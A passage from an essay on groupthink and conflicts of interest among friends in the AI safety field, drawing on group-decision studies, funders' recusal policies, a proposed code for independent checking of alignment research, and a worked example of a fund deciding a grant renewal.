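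When a leader speaks last, the others have less reason to pretend to agree, as members of Leana's groups seem to have done. Lumen Learning's similar advice, adapted partly from Janis, is that leaders should not state a preference at the outset and members should have an anonymous way to comment. But a group may then take an hour to work out what its most experienced member could have said in five minutes. Speaking last also achieves little if everyone already knows what the leader thinks, as they often will in a field where people share houses and publish their opinions online.

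It helps if members write down their own judgements before they meet. Someone who has already given a project 2 out of 10 can't easily claim later to have liked it all along, and the others can see the disagreement. This makes it harder to go along with the group despite private doubts. It takes time, though, because everyone has to read the documents beforehand.

In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist fund that supports some AI safety work, described a shared spreadsheet in which each manager could enter a vote and a suggested amount. Such a sheet keeps judgements independent only if managers can't see each other's entries before making their own.

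The voting rule may matter too. In 1993 Kameda and Sugimori studied entrapment, in which a group keeps investing in a failing course of action, and found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. When a decision has to be unanimous, one doubter holds everybody up, which must be especially uncomfortable among friends.

Requiring unanimity isn't always harmful, however. The car maker John DeLorean stood trial in Los Angeles in 1984 for conspiring to distribute $24 million worth of cocaine. According to *John DeLorean Trial*, the jurors saw a tape in which he called the drug "better than gold", so they could easily have convicted him quickly. Instead they deliberated for 29 hours and acquitted him, and jurors said afterwards that the government had entrapped him. Federal juries must be unanimous, so these jurors avoided groupthink and decided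 carefully under the same rule that did badly in the experiment.

Neck and Moorhead credited the jury's methodical procedures, but the jury also had no leader pushing for a verdict, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations. There is also no outside standard for judging whether the acquittal was correct. The jurors also didn't have to share a home with the defendant afterwards, as a grant-maker may have to with an applicant.

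### Responsibility and criticism

People in a group may also keep quiet because they expect someone else to take the blame. Kroon, Hart and Van Kreveld (1991), in *Managing Group Decision Making Processes*, had 140 Dutch students play prison administrators making three decisions about a riot. Some expected to answer for the decisions individually, some as a group, and the rest not at all.

The accountable groups found it harder to agree. More of their members tried to influence the outcome, and influence was more evenly spread. They also took fewer risks and made better decisions, judged against solutions from two experts. Individual accountability worked better than collective accountability, apparently because members could no longer "hide in the crowd". But only one person scored the decisions, so it is unknown whether a second scorer would have agreed.

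A follow-up, *Group Versus Individual Decision Making* (Kroon, Van Kreveld and Rabbie, 1992), supports accountability in general, but found that individual accountability worked no better than collective accountability. Both affected groups of men more than groups of women. The groups in the experiment ranked six applicants for a business degree.

Each decision should therefore have at least one person's name on it. This should help most when a group is putting off something unpleasant, such as ending a friend's project. Kroon and colleagues (1991) distinguished this kind of groupthink from shared over-optimism, which they did not expect accountability to reduce. Panel members who are thrilled by a new idea may be happy to put their names to it.

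Accountability could also backfire. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the threat of public embarrassment, which is a kind of accountability, made groups with a shared identity decide worse. No experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of accountability directly. A sensible precaution is to ask the named person to explain their reasoning when the decision is made, and later to judge them on that reasoning and not only on how the project turned out. Otherwise people may avoid unusual projects because a failure would be attributed to them.

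Groups can also agree in advance that members should criticise. *Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001) tested this in two studies, using a version of the unshared-information task like the one the three detectives faced. Groups with a norm of critical thought made better decisions, while a norm of consensus brought no improvement. Groups with a consensus norm valued facts that everyone already knew more highly, and how much members valued information predicted what the group decided.

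In the second study, the norms made no difference to people deciding alone. So a critical norm probably works by making people take their colleagues' information seriously, rather than by making each person think better. Such a norm should help a team of friends as much as any other team, as long as the criticism is about the work. In Hood and colleagues' study of student teams, personal conflict between friends was associated with worse performance.

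### Reviewers from outside the circle

These practices do little about mistakes that everyone in the group shares. For that, the group needs somebody who has read different things and talks to different people. Esser found only one laboratory study of isolation from outsiders, again by Moorhead and Montanari. The isolated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they consulted experts more often, which Janis's theory would not predict.

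The earlier example of researchers estimating how long a project will take shows why an outsider can help even if they know less. Suppose that three people each have a typical error of 6 months. The variance of their average's error is

12 + 8(a + b + c)

where a, b and c are the correlations between each pair's errors. If all three are friends and each correlation is 0.6, the variance is 26.4 and the typical error is 5.1 months. Now replace one friend with an outsider who is just as accurate, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the other two. The variance falls to 20 and the typical error to 4.5 months. The outsider's own typical error could be as high as 8.9 months before the group became less accurate than the three friends. The correlations are invented, but they show that a funder shouldn't reject an outside reviewer just for being somewhat less expert.

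AI safety research seems to get little outside checking of this kind. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University looked at ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026). None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an organised attempt to break a result) of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

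Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Researchers would disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and any privileged access to models. Independent critics would try at least once to break every major safety claim, and would publish their report alongside the paper. If researchers wanted to withhold dangerous details, a committee that included outsiders would decide, and its members would sign their names. The demands would grow with the stakes, so an early idea would need little more than clear labelling and disclosure, while a claim used to justify releasing a model would need nearly everything in the code.

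The code treats reviewers as independent if they belong to a separate team or have no affiliation with the study. In a field where people from different organisations share houses, such a reviewer could still be a close friend of the lead researcher. The code would work better if it also required reviewers to be socially independent of the researchers, or at least to disclose close friendships with them.

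The code would also take time and money. A company that was the only one to accept hostile checks would lose time to its competitors, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and regulators to require or pay for them. Funders, for example, might spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Navaie describes the code as a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that research done this way is more reliable.

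### Recusal

A grant-maker may find it hard to reject a friend, and may not notice that they are being generous. Recusal, which means staying out of the decision, removes both problems. The Hewlett Foundation, a general charitable foundation, requires directors, advisers and staff to disclose any conflict before a decision and then take no part in it (*Conflict of Interest Policy*, 2020). The policy covers close relationships as well as money.

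Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is more flexible. When a grant investigator discloses that an applicant is a close friend, partner or mentor, the legal team recommends what to do. The investigator may only have to tell the people approving the grant, may need an independent reviewer to assess it, or may have to withdraw. The recommendation depends on the strength of the conflict, the risk of real or apparent bias, and whether another reasonable reviewer is available.

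That last condition is practical, but it weakens the safeguard most in research areas that few people understand, because those people are more likely to know each other and are harder to replace. The public summary doesn't include figures for how often investigators have to withdraw, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters. The policy is stricter than the funder's past practice in one respect. It now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, whereas the 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for the funder's executive director.

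Grantmakers in effective altruism disagree about whether friendship should require recusal. *COI policies for grantmakers*, written in July 2023, suggests that friends and housemates should disclose the relationship but need not recuse themselves. It quotes another grant programme that accepts proposals to fund friends, colleagues and even oneself, with extra screening. That programme treats romantic partners as the main conflict it can't get around. *COI policies for grantmakers* also suggests considering whether it would be awkward to turn the person down. This may be the best test of whether a friendship creates a conflict of interest, since some people could easily refuse a housemate they rarely see but not an old friend who lives abroad.

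The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar argument in 2020 over a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*. One side worried that if a manager with a conflict of interest withdrew, the others would have to take that manager's word that the grant was good, or else miss some of the best opportunities. The other side answered that a policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager still makes the decision in practice, and that other managers should research the application themselves.

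One compromise is to let the friend supply facts but not vote. Some effective-altruist fund managers say that when one of them is close to an applicant, that manager withdraws from the decision but still sends comments to the colleague investigating the grant. They also describe a harder case, in which an applicant lives with the only manager who understands the research. An outside reviewer would be the obvious solution, if the fund can find one.

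Recusal is less practical when more people know each other. Suppose a fund has five managers and needs three to make a decision. If each has an independent 20% chance of being too close to the applicant, at least three will be free to decide 94% of the time. If the chance is 50%, at least three will be free only 50% of the time. In reality, friendships come in clusters, so all five managers might be too close to a popular applicant to decide.

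Procedures also take time that small funds may not have. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and approved 263, worth about $9.1 million. Three hours of outside review for every application would have taken about 2,600 hours, or nearly a year and a half of one person's full-time work. Reviewing only 263 applications, the number approved, would have taken about 800 hours.

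### Keeping the friendships

A more drastic remedy would be for people in AI safety to stop living with colleagues and see less of them outside work. They would have fewer conflicts of interest and less to lose by disagreeing, and they might make fewer of the same mistakes. But teams of friends tend to get more done, and people who know each other seem to pool their knowledge better. Someone who hears at lunch that a friend's experiment has failed can change their own plans that afternoon, months before a paper appears.

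Friends also support each other through work that many people find stressful. In a recent survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may be too high for the field as a whole. But being surrounded by colleagues all day may add to the stress.

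Friends outside the field could help with this, and with decisions too. The resident who wrote about a summer at Constellation suggests that people who don't share the field's assumptions can also help check one's reasoning. An old friend probably can't judge whether an interpretability method works, but can ask why somebody is still on a project after complaining about it for months, and has nothing to lose if the project ends. These friendships take time to maintain, particularly for people who have moved to Berkeley from another city.

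The evidence against friendship is weak, so giving up group houses would mean losing a lot for an uncertain benefit. It makes more sense to keep friends from deciding about each other's money and jobs. The rule should be stricter for romance between funders and the people they fund. *COI policies for grantmakers* recommends that grant-makers not date anyone they have funded until their roles have changed, so that nobody starts or stays in a relationship for the sake of a grant.

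### One grant, step by step

Suppose the housemates with the failing project ask a fund for another $200,000 to continue for a year. The fund's five managers have all met the applicants at parties. Before anyone reads the application, the managers disclose their ties. Ana is a close friend of the lead researcher and would find it awkward to say no, so she withdraws. The other four know the applicants only slightly and stay.

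Ana knows from a conversation at the house that the team can't reproduce its main result. Passing this on might betray a confidence, but keeping quiet might waste $200,000. She suggests that the fund ask every renewal applicant which results they have tried and failed to reproduce. The housemates answer honestly, and their answer goes to everyone assessing the grant.

The fund also pays a statistician from outside the community to read the application. The four managers and the statistician then separately write down their estimates of the chance that the project will produce a useful method within a year. The managers have agreed that if the chance is below 40%, the money would do more good elsewhere.

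| Assessor | Estimate before the meeting | Estimate after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who chairs the fund | 60% | 35% |
| Chloe | 55% | 30% |
| David | 50% | 30% |
| Emma | 20% | 20% |
| Statistician | 15% | Did not attend |

The managers' first estimates average 46%, so without a discussion they would have renewed the grant. Emma has the lowest estimate and speaks first. She has heard that another group has already solved most of the problem, which none of the others knew. Chloe reads out the review, in which the statistician argues that the main result was probably a fluke. Ben speaks last. If he had opened the meeting by praising the project, Emma might have decided that her information was only a rumour.

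The managers consider renewing in full, stopping now, or paying $50,000 for three months in which the team would try once more to reproduce its result. They vote in writing, and three of the four choose the three-month option. Chloe signs a one-page explanation of the decision, including what result would justify more money and when the fund will check. She also tells the applicants that Ana took no part in the decision, which may spare Ana some tension at the house.

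The managers could still be wrong, because the statistician might have misunderstood the method or the other group's solution might not work. The process also took about 20 hours of people's time, worth perhaps $2,000, and left the applicants waiting an extra two weeks to learn whether they had an income. For a $200,000 grant, the process is worth the $2,000 if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a complete waste of the money. For a $10,000 grant, the chance would have to be above 20%, so the fund might skip the statistician and the meeting and just have two managers who aren't close to the applicant score the application separately.
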